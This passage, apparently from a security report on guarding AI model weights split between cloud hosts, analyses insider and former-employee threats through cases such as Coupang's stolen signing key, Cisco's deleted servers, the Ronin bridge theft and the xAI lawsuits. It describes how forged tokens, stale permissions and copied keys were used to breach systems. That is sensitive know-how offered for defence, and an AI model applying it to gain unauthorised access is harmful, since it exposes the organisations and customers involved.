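Splitting a secret between two hosts can protect it much less if the developer's mistakes at the two hosts are not independent. Suppose the developer has a 2% chance each year of exposing its storage at any one host. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of exposing both in the same year is 2% of 2%, or 0.04%. If the developer always copies its settings from one host to the other, and any mistake exposes the storage at both, the chance is 2%, which is 50 times higher.

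In practice the ratio would be smaller, because hosts differ. A developer that copied Capital One's firewall settings to Google Cloud in early 2019 might have avoided a breach there, because Google's metadata service required an extra header in each request. Choosing hosts with different designs gives some protection against a repeated mistake. It gives less protection against excessive permissions, which are dangerous at any host once an attacker finds a way to use the role that holds them.

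Engineers can also repeat a mistake without copying any settings. Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 entities, so the error was evidently easy to make, and a team that misunderstands permissions at one host may well do so at the next. The two errors don't have to exist at the same time. Thompson held Capital One's data for almost four months before the bank knew. A thief with one share could wait for the developer to make a mistake at the other host, unless the developer had meanwhile replaced both shares with a new pair.

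The obvious precaution is to have a different team configure each host and check its own settings without starting from the other team's. That takes more work than reusing one set of files, and a small developer may not have enough specialists to do it. If one engineer writes the settings for both hosts and later leaves, that person may also know about the mistake and where both servers are, without scanning.

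## Credentials that still work after the job ends

Retained access is a credential or permission that outlasts the need for it. Thompson apparently left Amazon without any, but other former employees have used old credentials to copy customers' data or delete a company's servers. If an employer forgets to withdraw someone's access, that person can use it after leaving without help from anyone inside.

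### Why closing an account is not enough

Personal accounts are the easiest credentials to withdraw, because each belongs to one named employee and stops working once the employer disables it. The main difficulty is finding them all, since an engineer may have separate accounts at two cloud providers, on a code-sharing site and on a test server that everyone else has forgotten.

Long-lived access keys take more work to withdraw. An access key is a string of characters that a program presents to a cloud provider in place of a password, and a long-lived one has no expiry date. An engineer might create one for a program that makes nightly backups, so the key may have no connection to the engineer's own account. To withdraw it, the employer has to know it exists, delete it and give the backup program a new one. A shared password, such as the emergency login for a piece of network equipment, has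 no single owner, so the employer has to change it for everyone who stays whenever someone who knows it leaves.

Access keys and shared passwords work for whoever holds them. A server checks only that the key is valid, so a former engineer who kept a copy of a backup program's key can still use it. Disabling the engineer's account doesn't prevent this, because the server doesn't check whether the person using the key still has an account.

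A signing key is more dangerous, because its holder can create new credentials. When a customer logs in to a website, the site usually checks the password once and then issues a token, a short message that states who the customer is and when the login expires. The site adds a signature calculated with its secret signing key, and its other servers check that signature instead of asking for the password again. Someone with a copy of the key can write a token in any customer's name, sign it and enter that customer's account. Closing the thief's own account doesn't prevent this, and neither does changing every customer's password. The company has to replace the key and make all its servers reject the old one, which also logs out everyone whose token was signed with it.

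When one organisation lets another use its systems, the second may be unable to withdraw a departing employee's access itself. For example, if an AI developer lets a contractor's systems read files the developer stores with a cloud provider, the developer has to end that permission. It may not learn that the contractor's engineer has left or that the project is over, and the contractor has little reason to remind it.

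### The signing key at Coupang

An engineer at Coupang, which runs South Korea's largest online shopping site, helped design and build the system that checks customers' logins, and so learned its weaknesses. South Korea's science ministry found in February 2026 that the engineer had stolen a signing key and left the company in November 2024, Claims Journal reported. Coupang did not promptly invalidate the key. The engineer tried to get in during January 2025, succeeded in April and kept access until November.

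The server that controlled entry to Coupang's systems should have admitted only people whose tokens Coupang had issued after a login. The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Data Leak of Around 33.67 Million Records* reports that investigators found the server did not check for this, so a forged token with a genuine signature was enough to get in. The engineer first tested forged tokens on some accounts, then collected data with an automated program that used 2,313 internet addresses. Nam (2026) reports in *Korean gov't confirms 33.67 mil. user records leaked in Coupang breach* that the intruder opened the page listing customers' delivery addresses 148 million times, or roughly 700,000 times a day for seven months.

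Coupang noticed the intrusion only after customers complained about a threatening email from the intruder. Hwang, a reporter for the news site DigitalToday, wrote that the company set the same alarm threshold for pages containing personal information as for ordinary product pages, where heavy traffic is normal.

Replacing the key when the engineer left would have stopped this attack, but other staff could have carried out the same one. South Korea's privacy regulator found that Coupang's key management system displayed signing keys in readable form even to people who didn't need them for their work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine*. Coupang's rules said that signing keys must stay inside that system, but the ministry's investigators found one on a current developer's laptop. AJP's *Coupang may face fines of up to $1 bn* reported a claim by Choi Min-hee,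 who chairs the parliamentary committee on science and communications, that the keys stayed valid for five to ten years. Keys that last that long won't expire soon enough to protect a company that forgets to replace them when someone leaves.

### How much data the engineer took

The ministry counted 33,673,817 leaked user records, while Coupang has emphasised a figure of about 3,000. The regulator and the intruder gave other numbers.

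| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 33,673,817 | Science ministry, February 2026 | Visits to the page where members edit their details, according to access logs |
| About 37.55 million | Privacy regulator, June 2026 | 33.22 million members, plus at least 4.33 million other people whose details members had saved for deliveries |
| About 3,000 | Coupang | Accounts whose data the engineer stored |
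| 120 million addresses and 560 million order records | The intruder, in an extortion email | Data the intruder claimed to have |

In a statement that December, Coupang (2025) acknowledged that the intruder had reached 33 million accounts, but said the intruder had stored information from only about 3,000 and then deleted it. The ministry used Coupang's servers to work out what the intruder had opened, whereas Coupang's lower figure covers what the intruder kept and comes mainly from the intruder's own devices, which the security company Mandiant examined. Choi Woo-hyuk, the ministry official who presented the findings, told reporters that "calling it an access does not mean less liability."

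The regulator's total is higher than the ministry's because it included people who had no Coupang account. Its count of members is slightly lower because it left out repeat visits and members who had since closed their accounts.

The ministry's figure and Coupang's could both be correct, but Coupang's is harder to verify. Coupang wrote in its *Update on the November 29 personal information incident* that it had recovered every device "known to have been used" in the attack, and that the evidence was consistent with about 3,000 stored accounts. The intruder's program could also send data to a cloud server abroad, and no surviving records show whether it did. Hwang reported that Coupang deleted about five months of app access logs after the regulator ordered it to preserve evidence.

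The extortion emails are weak evidence of a larger theft, since a blackmailer has reason to exaggerate. *Coupang Data Breach* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the emails contained samples of real customers' purchases, but a few thousand stored accounts could have supplied those. Neither Coupang nor the regulator has found evidence that anyone published the data.

The ministry's way of counting is safer for someone guarding a share of a secret, because a thief can copy the share without altering the original and keep the copy on a device that investigators never find. The owner therefore has to assume that anyone who could open the share has a copy.

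The regulator fined Coupang 624.7 billion won. Of that, 423.6 billion was for the leak, and most of the rest was for tracking its members on other websites, which was unrelated. On November 5, 2026, a Seoul court rejected Coupang's lawsuit over the leak portion of the fine, about $315 million, according to The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026). Fines this large give a company a strong reason to replace its keys, but they come too late to protect an owner whose secret has already leaked.

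### Cisco's deleted servers

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh resigned from the networking company Cisco in about April 2018. On September 24 that year, he entered Cisco's systems on AWS without permission and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines supporting WebEx Teams, Cisco's service for video meetings and messages. More than 16,000 accounts stopped working for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million on staff time for repairs and refunded customers more than $1 million.

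The U.S. Department of Justice described Ramesh's case in *San Jose Man Pleads Guilty To Damaging Cisco's Network* (2020) and *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network*. Both releases confirm that he deployed the code from his own Google Cloud account, but neither explains why he could still get into Cisco's systems. ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* reports that he used his AWS key, and that his job on Cisco's platform team had given him access to the servers. If that is right, a key from his old job still worked five months after he left.

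Only AWS held Cisco's machines, and Ramesh ran his code from Google Cloud. As far as these accounts show, he never worked for AWS. He retained access through Cisco's customer account, and AWS had no obvious way of knowing that a Cisco engineer had resigned. If Cisco had kept one share of a secret on AWS and another on a second cloud, and had forgotten to cancel Ramesh's keys at both, he could have reached both shares without help from either host.

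None of this involves a former employee of a host using leftover operator access. The Coupang case is the nearest equivalent, because the engineer had helped build the company's login system. Cloud providers have login systems too, and an engineer who left one with a comparable signing key might be able to pose as any of its customers. That would expose the shares at that host, but a second host with its own keys would still be safe from the engineer unless they had also taken a key from there.

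### The Ronin bridge

The theft of digital currency from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 is the closest of these cases to an attack on a split secret. The game company Sky Mavis created Ronin, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions), for its game Axie Infinity. The bridge let players move money between Ronin and Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Every withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators, the servers that approve transactions (Fortune, 2022). Each validator had a complete key rather than a share in Shamir's sense, but the threshold worked in the same way, because someone who controlled only four validators could take nothing.

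Sky Mavis ran four of Ronin's nine validators, and the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game Axie Infinity, ran another. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic and asked the DAO to help it provide free transactions. The DAO added Sky Mavis to an allowlist that let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the arrangement ended in December, but the permission stayed in place.

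The following March, attackers compromised a Sky Mavis employee's account and used it to get into the company's systems, where they took control of its four validators. They obtained a fifth signature, the DAO's, through a company server that could still use the old permission. They withdrew 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar per unit. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation sponsored by North Korea.

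No former employee took part in the attack. The attackers compromised the account of someone who still worked at Sky Mavis and left later. The retained access belonged to a company, which could still act for another organisation three months after the need had ended. Because nobody had left, the access would not have been found through offboarding, in which an employer withdraws a leaver's accounts, keys, devices and permissions.

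Sky Mavis was one signature short of the threshold, so a thief should have needed to compromise at least two organisations. The forgotten permission reduced that to one, but only because Sky Mavis already controlled so many validators. If nine separate organisations had each run one validator, a thief inside Sky Mavis would have had two of the five required signatures, even with the permission. A developer that splits a secret therefore needs to know how many shares each organisation holds and which organisations can act for one another.

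Sky Mavis responded by planning to require eight of nine signatures and to add more validators. With a threshold of eight, the same attackers would have been three signatures short, but two failed validators would be enough to block every withdrawal.

The company discovered the theft six days later, when a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't. Copying the shares of a model's weights removes nothing, so a user's complaint would be unlikely to reveal that kind of theft.

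### How common retained access is

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, examined 49 incidents of sabotage by insiders and found that most of the saboteurs were former employees who had held technical jobs. PropertyCasualty360 (2005) reported that only 43% had authorised access when they struck. Dawn Cappelli of CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some organisations did nothing to disable a leaver's access, while others went through the steps but missed a single gap, which the leaver found.

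A later CERT study, *Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis* by Flynn, Clark and colleagues, covered 46 cases. In 27 of them, the records were good enough to show whether the saboteur had used the employer's systems after the job ended, and 17 of those 27 (63%) had. Because the records don't settle the other 19 cases, the share across all 46 could be anywhere from 37% to 78%.

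Most of the attacks came soon after the job ended, and all but two of those with known dates began within 141 days. This suggests that withdrawing access promptly would prevent much sabotage. Theft may follow a different pattern, because saboteurs often act out of anger at losing a job, while someone who wants to steal a valuable secret can wait for access to a second share.

We can't use these studies to estimate how many leavers keep access, because they start from people who went on to do damage. If a company had 1,000 former employees, 300 of them with a working credential, and one of those 300 deleted its backups, a collection of sabotage cases would record only that one person. Flynn and colleagues call their own results inconclusive, partly because they lacked a comparison group, and give an example of how this can mislead. In CERT's cases, 30% of saboteurs had been arrested before,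 but about 30% of all American adults have been arrested by the age of 23, so the arrest rate doesn't distinguish saboteurs from other adults.

Measurements of old cloud keys avoid this problem by counting credentials whether or not anyone misuses them. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) covers thousands of organisations that use AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. Among AWS user accounts with an active access key, 30% had one more than three years old, compared with 20% in 2023. For the accounts that programs use on Google Cloud, the share rose from about 17% to 29% over the same period. For Microsoft's equivalent, it fell from about 17% in 2024 to about 13%. In an earlier edition, Datadog also found that more than half of the AWS users with keys over a year old had credentials that nobody had used for 90 days.

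Some of the people who have seen a key will probably leave the company within three years. SignalFire estimated annual turnover at large technology companies at 9%. If engineers leave at that rate, about a quarter of those employed when the key was new will have left after three years. If five engineers had seen the key, and each decided independently whether to leave, the chance that at least one has left is about 76%. A former employee does not necessarily have the key, however, because its creator may still work for the company or may have left without keeping a copy.

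Datadog sells security monitoring, so it benefits when customers worry about old keys. Its sample includes only its own customers, who may be more careful than average, since they pay for monitoring, or may have larger and older systems. The trend within the sample is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

Surveys that ask leavers whether their old logins still work get closer to the question, but the answers are hard to interpret. People may not have tried their logins, which would be illegal in some places, or may not want to admit that they did. Unless the survey separates them, a working password for a company newsletter counts the same as an administrator's key. Security vendors commission many of these surveys and have a commercial interest in finding that many old logins still work. A better test would be for a host to check the credentials of everyone who left in the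 past year and see which ones its systems still accept.

### Expiry dates, hardware and rotation

Flynn and colleagues recommend a termination procedure that closes all of a leaver's accounts and live connections, recovers devices and badges, and changes every remaining password, including those for shared accounts, network equipment and test systems. The employer should also tell the leaver's colleagues, who might otherwise lend a login to someone they believe still works there. To carry out these steps, the employer needs a complete record of what each employee could use, but that record won't include a key copied to a private laptop.

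Short-lived credentials, like the temporary ones that AWS issues to customers' servers, make a record of credentials less important. Both engineers and programs can use them, and a leaver's copy stops working, perhaps within an hour, even if the employer forgets about it. Companies often combine them with single sign-on, in which staff log in through one central system that confirms their identity to other services. In Datadog's sample, 63% of organisations let staff into AWS's control panel only through single sign-on.

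Among organisations that deploy software with GitHub Actions, an automation service, 54% used only short-lived credentials to reach AWS, compared with 22% for Google Cloud and 5% for Azure. A developer that has eliminated permanent keys at one host shouldn't assume that its engineers have done the same at another.

Short-lived credentials also shift much of the risk to the system that issues them. Someone with a stolen signing key, like the one at Coupang, can write a token with any expiry date the system will accept. Single sign-on makes this a particular problem for a split secret. An AI developer that uses one sign-on system for all its hosts can shut a leaver out of every host at once, but a leaver who has copied that system's signing key could pose as a current engineer at all of them, because each host accepts whatever the system signs. Separate sign-on systems for the separate shares,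 run by different administrators, would remove this shared weakness, but the developer would have to offboard people more than once.

Hardware-bound keys prevent copying because a special chip creates the key and produces signatures on request, but never releases the key. An engineer who returns the device, or loses permission to use the machine containing the chip, has no copy to take to the next job. If Coupang had kept its signing key in such a chip, the engineer could not have left with it.

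Even with this protection, an engineer with permission to request signatures could, while still employed, have the chip sign a token that stays valid for years, and keep the token. Hardware would also have done little about the forgotten permission at Ronin, because the attackers could get the DAO's signature without taking its key. An expiry date on the permission would have been simpler. If the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign for one month at a time, the permission would have lapsed long before the attack.

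Employers can also set rules that reject even a valid key if the request comes from an unfamiliar network or account. Datadog found that 55% of the organisations in its AWS sample had some rule of this kind. Such a rule might have stopped Ramesh, whose code ran in his own Google Cloud account. It wouldn't stop an intruder who first takes over a machine inside the permitted network, as the attackers did at Sky Mavis.

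Rotation means replacing a secret so that old copies stop working. Rotating a key at each departure is manageable for a small team. If ten people know the key and 9% leave each year, the company needs to replace it about once a year. If 1,000 people could have seen it, about 90 leave each year, and the company would have to replace it every four days. At that size it makes more sense to rotate automatically on a fixed schedule and to reduce the number of people who can see the key.

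The owner of a split secret can also rotate the shares without changing the secret. Take the number 37, split modulo 101 into shares of 82 and 56. Adding 10 to one share and subtracting 10 from the other gives 92 and 46, which still add up to 37. A leaver who copied the old 82 and later obtains the new 46 gets 27 instead of 37, and can't correct it without knowing that the owner's random number was 10. Both hosts have to delete their old shares, including any in backups, or the leaver could still find a matching pair.

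Rotation doesn't help if a leaver copied both shares before the change, because they already have the secret. Similarly, if a developer encrypts its weights and splits only the encryption key, changing the key protects only the copies the developer encrypts afterwards. The old key still opens any encrypted copy the leaver took.

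## Knowledge of a host's infrastructure that leaves with its staff

Retained knowledge is what a person still knows about a former employer's systems, from memory or from copied files. For example, a former engineer may still know how the network fits together after the employer cancels their password. How much this helps someone trying to reach a share depends on how detailed the knowledge is, how long it stays accurate and whether other engineers already have it.

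An engineer who leaves a host after four years probably remembers which team runs the storage service and roughly how the network fits together, but not the addresses of thousands of machines. Copied files preserve far more detail and are just as useful to someone who never worked there. Prosecutors accused the Google engineer Linwei Ding of taking such files about AI infrastructure. But copying often leaves a download record, so an employer has some chance of noticing it.

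Employers can claim only some of this knowledge as their own. An engineer who learned to run Kubernetes at one company may use that skill anywhere, but a list of a host's servers that don't record logins is that host's secret. Knowledge of how to build a large AI cluster is harder to classify, because an engineer who has built one has general experience but also remembers one company's particular solutions.

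The table applies these distinctions to a typical large host. Emergency access is a procedure that gives staff extra permissions when something breaks.

| What a former engineer may know | How they usually keep it | How long it stays accurate | General skill or employer's secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network layout, such as which machines can reach the storage servers | Outline from memory, details from files | Months to years | Secret in its details |
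| Monitoring gaps, meaning activity that raises no alarm | Memory | Until someone fixes the gap | Secret |
| Who approves emergency access, and how | Memory | Until the staff or procedure change | Secret |
| How to build a cluster, including cabling, power and cooling | Methods from memory, drawings from files | Years | Mostly skill, with some secrets |
| How to run common software | Memory | Years | General skill |

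### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers, including that an army should suffer no harm if its cipher system fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the keys. An army can't invent a new cipher every time a soldier deserts, but it can issue new keys. Similarly, a host can replace its keys when an engineer resigns, even though it can't rebuild its infrastructure each time.

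Secret sharing meets the principle because a former engineer who knows exactly how a developer split its secret, and which hosts hold the shares, learns nothing about the secret with fewer shares than the threshold.

The computers that store the shares are harder to protect in this way. If a host met the principle completely, a former engineer with a perfect map of its network would still need a working credential to read anything. But a large host has a huge number of settings, and its staff will have set some of them wrongly. Someone who knows the system can find those mistakes faster and set off fewer alarms while looking.

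A host can't assume that a former engineer's knowledge of its network is harmless just because some of it is out of date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intruder inside the network is looking for one storage server among 20,000 machines, and that each machine tried carries a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm. An intruder who searches at random has only about a 5% chance of finding the server before an alarm goes off. A former engineer who remembers where the storage servers are might need to try only 20 machines, and would have a 98% chance. If the network had changed so much that the engineer had to try 200, the chance would still be 82%.

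A host can judge which kinds of retained knowledge are dangerous by asking whether it would still be safe if it published them. A well-run host could safely publish its network layout and its methods for building clusters, because these help only an attacker who has some other way in. Skill with common software matters even less, since many thousands of outsiders have it.

A monitoring gap fails the test. If the alarms don't cover a certain kind of download, the host is relying on nobody knowing that, and the only remedy is to fix the alarms. Whether emergency access passes depends on the procedure. If the approver has to use a hardware key, a leaver gains little from knowing the approver's name, but if a convincing phone call is enough, knowing whom to call and how staff usually word the request may be almost as good as having a password. Any passwords or recovery codes that a leaver remembers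 are keys in Kerckhoffs's sense, so the host has to replace them.

The engineer behind the theft at Coupang knew the login system's weaknesses, but needed the stolen signing key to exploit them in that way.

### xAI's lawsuits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Employers sometimes go to court to stop a former employee's knowledge from reaching a competitor. Eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and nearly all went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI sued one of the eight, and then OpenAI, over methods for building datacenters and source code for its Grok models.

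xAI filed the first lawsuit on August 28 against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on training Grok, and accused him of copying its source code to a personal cloud account. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* reports xAI's claim that Li signed a certificate on August 1 falsely stating that he had returned all company material and deleted any confidential information. If so, the certificate strengthened xAI's legal case but did not protect the code.

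On September 2, Judge Rita Lin ordered Li to hand over his personal devices and temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor of xAI (Courthouse News, *Elon Musk’s xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*, 2025). OpenAI then withdrew its job offer.

xAI sued OpenAI later that month. It claimed that OpenAI had recruited people for what they knew, and that a senior finance executive had taken with him the "secret sauce" of building datacenters quickly. An amended complaint that autumn listed designs for computing clusters, cabling, power distribution, cooling and suppliers' prices among xAI's secrets, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, an analysis by a Boston law firm.

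OpenAI (2025) denied the central accusations in its formal answer to the first complaint and challenged their legal basis in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025). Judge Lin gave her provisional views on each employee in the *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and dismissed the amended complaint on February 24, 2026.

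| What xAI alleged | What OpenAI replied | What Lin concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Li copied xAI's source code while OpenAI was recruiting him | It did not ask for the code or receive it | xAI gave no facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged him, and he never worked there |
| Li revealed secrets in a presentation at his interview | The presentation never happened | Even if it did, xAI gave no facts suggesting that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets |
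| Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer, copied source code and a recording of Musk before joining OpenAI | By xAI's own account, he deleted the code before he started | Copying files before a new job does not show that he used them in it |
| The finance executive took datacenter methods to OpenAI | It did not target him for that knowledge, and had no contact with him until weeks after he left xAI | His hostility when xAI asked him for a signed certificate does not show that he used secrets |

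Lin did not decide whether any of the employees had stolen anything, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether they would make the defendant liable. Lin wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees", but OpenAI was the only defendant.

The employees and OpenAI admitted fairly little. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), xAI alleged that Li had confessed to stealing its secrets. In separate litigation, he refused to say whether he had shared any with OpenAI, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Courthouse News reported that two other former employees admitted keeping work chats on their own devices. OpenAI acknowledged that it values AI experience when hiring and that a recruiter had sent Li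 a link to online storage. It said the link led to documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload anything to it.

OpenAI also accused xAI of careless security, saying it had staff use personal messaging apps for work and sometimes kept sending company information to staff's devices after they left. If this is true, some former staff received new information about xAI without having to copy anything.

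The datacenter claims are the most relevant to hosts but among the least supported. The law firm Beck Reed Riden reported an allegation that the finance executive took a confidential plan for expanding xAI's datacenters, but Lin mentions only the executive's hostility to signing the certificate. The firm's summary is unreliable on at least one point, since it describes Li using OpenAI's network during his first days there, and Li never worked at OpenAI.

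xAI also alleged that another former employee, after starting at OpenAI, tried to open an internal xAI document about improving datacenters, but failed. If so, the person still knew that the document existed and might be useful, but had no working access to it.

### The two dismissals

xAI brought its claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law that covers acquiring a trade secret by improper means, as well as disclosing or using one without the owner's consent. To hold OpenAI responsible, xAI had to show that OpenAI did one of these things itself, encouraged its recruits to do so, or employed people who used the secrets in their work there. In February, Lin found no facts in the complaint that supported any of these claims, and wrote that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation.

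Lin gave xAI until March 17 to try again. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she refused it a six-month pause to gather evidence because it should have investigated before suing. In *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026), the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler points out that xAI's early success against Li had made this case harder, because by keeping him out of OpenAI, xAI lost any chance of showing that he had used its secrets there.

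The new complaint focused on Li's interview presentation. According to xAI, OpenAI normally asks candidates to present a past project, and engineers working on similar problems attended Li's talk. xAI said his slides described which of its training methods had worked best and were marked "confidential material" on the first page.

Lin dismissed this version on June 15 in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California). She held that asking candidates about their previous work is routine in hiring and does not amount to asking for trade secrets. xAI hadn't said whether Li showed the slides. Even if he did, the interviewers could have taken the label to mean that his talks with OpenAI were confidential. Lin added that a company "acquires" a secret under the act only if it does something to get it, so merely being told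 the secret is not enough.

Because Lin dismissed the case without leave to amend, xAI could not file an amended complaint. Her ruling doesn't permit a candidate to disclose secrets, and a company that asks for them or knowingly uses them can still be liable. But if an engineer from one host describes its storage network at a job interview with another, the first host would have trouble holding the second responsible unless it could show that the interviewers sought its secrets or later used them. Getting that evidence usually requires access to the competitor's internal records.

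### Inevitable disclosure

Some courts allow an employer to argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the person can't avoid using the old employer's secrets. Under this doctrine, called inevitable disclosure, the employer doesn't have to prove that the employee copied a file or revealed anything.

California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Tishler traces the rule to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002), in which a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete clause, which California policy forbids. An engineer who had promised only to keep cooling designs confidential would be barred from working for anyone else who cools datacenters, without having agreed to that restriction.

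Illinois accepts the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *PepsiCo, Inc. v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applied Illinois law to William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for its drinks and had accepted a senior job at its competitor Quaker Oats. The court thought he would inevitably rely on those plans when making decisions for Quaker's Gatorade and Snapple. It upheld an order keeping him out of the new job until May 1995, about six months after he accepted it, although PepsiCo had not shown that he took any documents.

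An engineer who knows where a host will build next year might therefore have to wait several months before taking a similar job with a rival in Illinois, but could start at once in California. The federal act is closer to California's approach because it bars courts from restricting someone's new job merely because of what that person knows. A court can impose a restriction when there is evidence of copying. Lin could temporarily keep Li out of a job, even in California, because xAI had given her such evidence.

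The law therefore lets people take their general skills to a new employer. A host's secrets stay legally protected after an employee leaves, and the employee may not disclose or use them. But in California an employer can't stop someone from working for a rival just because that person remembers confidential details. A developer with shares at both hosts should plan for people at the second host to know those details, whether or not they may lawfully use them.

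### What patents show about knowledge and hiring

Economists have used patents to measure how knowledge moves with people. A patent publicly describes an invention and cites earlier patents on related work. If a company cites an engineer's old patents more often after hiring them, the engineer may have brought the knowledge along.

*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) examines citations to important semiconductor patents and the careers of the engineers who held them. In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, later inventions nearby were especially likely to build on those patents. Almeida and Kogut linked this pattern to engineers moving between local companies.

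*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to pass to the new employer if that company relied less on its own earlier technology, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, or if the engineer worked outside the company's main field. This suggests that a young neocloud with few established designs would learn more from a hyperscaler's engineers than another hyperscaler would, though the study did not cover cloud companies.

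Singh and Agrawal (2011) estimated the size of the effect in *Recruiting for Ideas*. They compared how often companies cited a recruit's earlier patents before and after hiring the person, using similar patents by other inventors as a control. Citations rose by about 219% on average. The recruits' use of their own earlier ideas accounted for almost half of the increase, so much of the knowledge stayed with the person who brought it. A company rarely cites any particular patent, so even an increase this large can amount to few additional citations.

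These studies are good evidence that companies use an engineer's earlier work more after hiring the engineer. They reveal much less about operational secrets, because every cited patent was already public and nobody patents details such as a monitoring gap or the name of the person who approves emergency access. Patent lawyers and examiners also add some citations themselves, so a citation doesn't always mean that the inventor knew the earlier work. The studies also leave out technicians and administrators who never apply for patents.

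Companies used an inventor's patents more after hiring the inventor, even though they could have read them all along. Unwritten knowledge probably depends even more on the person who has it, though patent data can't confirm this.

### Attacking the old host and rebuilding its design

An engineer's knowledge of a former host's infrastructure can help someone attack that host. The engineer may cooperate willingly, or may answer a supposed recruiter's questions without realising what they are for. If two hosts each hold one share, this exposes at most the former host's share. The danger is greater if the engineer now has operator access at the other host, because the engineer could take that share directly and would then only have to break into the former host, whose systems are already familiar.

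An engineer can also weaken the new host unintentionally, by repeating a design mistake made at the old one. Suppose an engineer designs one host's emergency-access system and doesn't notice that any machine on the maintenance network can approve its own request. The engineer then joins a second host and builds a similar system from memory, with the same mistake. The two hosts now have a common cause of failure, and the engineer may never learn of it. An outsider who discovers the flaw at the first host can try it at the second and perhaps reach both shares.

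Trade-secret cases give some evidence that when a design moves to another company, its flaws can move with it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, in which the software company Autodesk alleged that a competitor's products had the same oddities and bugs as its own, and argued that the bugs could only have come from copying large parts of its code. In 2015 a court let the trade-secret claims go ahead.

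In *WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, WeRide accused its former chief executive of copying source code for a competitor, AllRide. WeRide's expert testified that AllRide could not have independently developed the driving abilities it showed ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide. AllRide had also put its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. The court found this evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against AllRide while the case continued.

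Both cases involved allegations of copied code, which can reproduce a flaw exactly. An engineer working from memory is more likely to repeat a bad idea, such as letting a machine approve its own request, than a particular programming error. Copied settings and code are therefore a stronger reason to suspect identical flaws than a shared former employee is.

An experienced engineer can also make the new host safer. Someone who spent a year repairing the first host's emergency-access system will probably avoid repeating its flaws at the second. Hosts can share a flaw without sharing any staff, because they buy the same software or because separate teams make the same mistake.

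Competing hosts can also keep different designs for years even when staff move between them. Google and AWS kept different designs for their metadata services while Google was hiring people from AWS.

A developer usually can't see inside its hosts' administrative systems to check whether the same people designed them. But it can treat any serious flaw at one host as a reason to ask about the other immediately, particularly if it knows engineers have moved between the two.

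## Personal ties between former colleagues

A former employee's knowledge of a cloud provider slowly goes out of date, but a friend who still works there can update it. The friend can also share a working login or do a favour.

Former colleagues share information more easily than they share access or do favours. One might mention over dinner that the storage team's alarms keep failing, without thinking of this as a disclosure, and the host will have no record of the conversation. A borrowed login lets the leaver into the host's systems directly, though the logs will show the friend's name. The leaver might instead ask the friend to copy a file, approve an emergency request or ignore an alarm. The friend may help out of loyalty, for money or under pressure, such as a threat to reveal something embarrassing. Organisations also do each other favours, and the forgotten permission at Ronin began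 as one, to help with heavy traffic.

An employer can end a former employee's retained access on its own by deleting the key or closing the account, but it can't remove a personal tie this way. The person who left may have no credentials, while a friend who stayed has them and needs them for work.

### *United States v. Nosal*

In 2004 the executive search firm Korn/Ferry passed over David Nosal, a regional director, for promotion, and he announced that he would leave. He agreed to spend another year finishing some searches as a contractor and not to compete with the firm, which he said was giving him "a lot of money" to "stay out of the market". According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Nosal* (2016), he secretly started a rival firm with several colleagues during that time and interviewed candidates under the name David Nelson. One of the colleagues, Becky Christian, left Korn/Ferry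 in January 2005 and set up a business from which Nosal took 80% of the fees. Another, Mark Jacobson, left a few months later.

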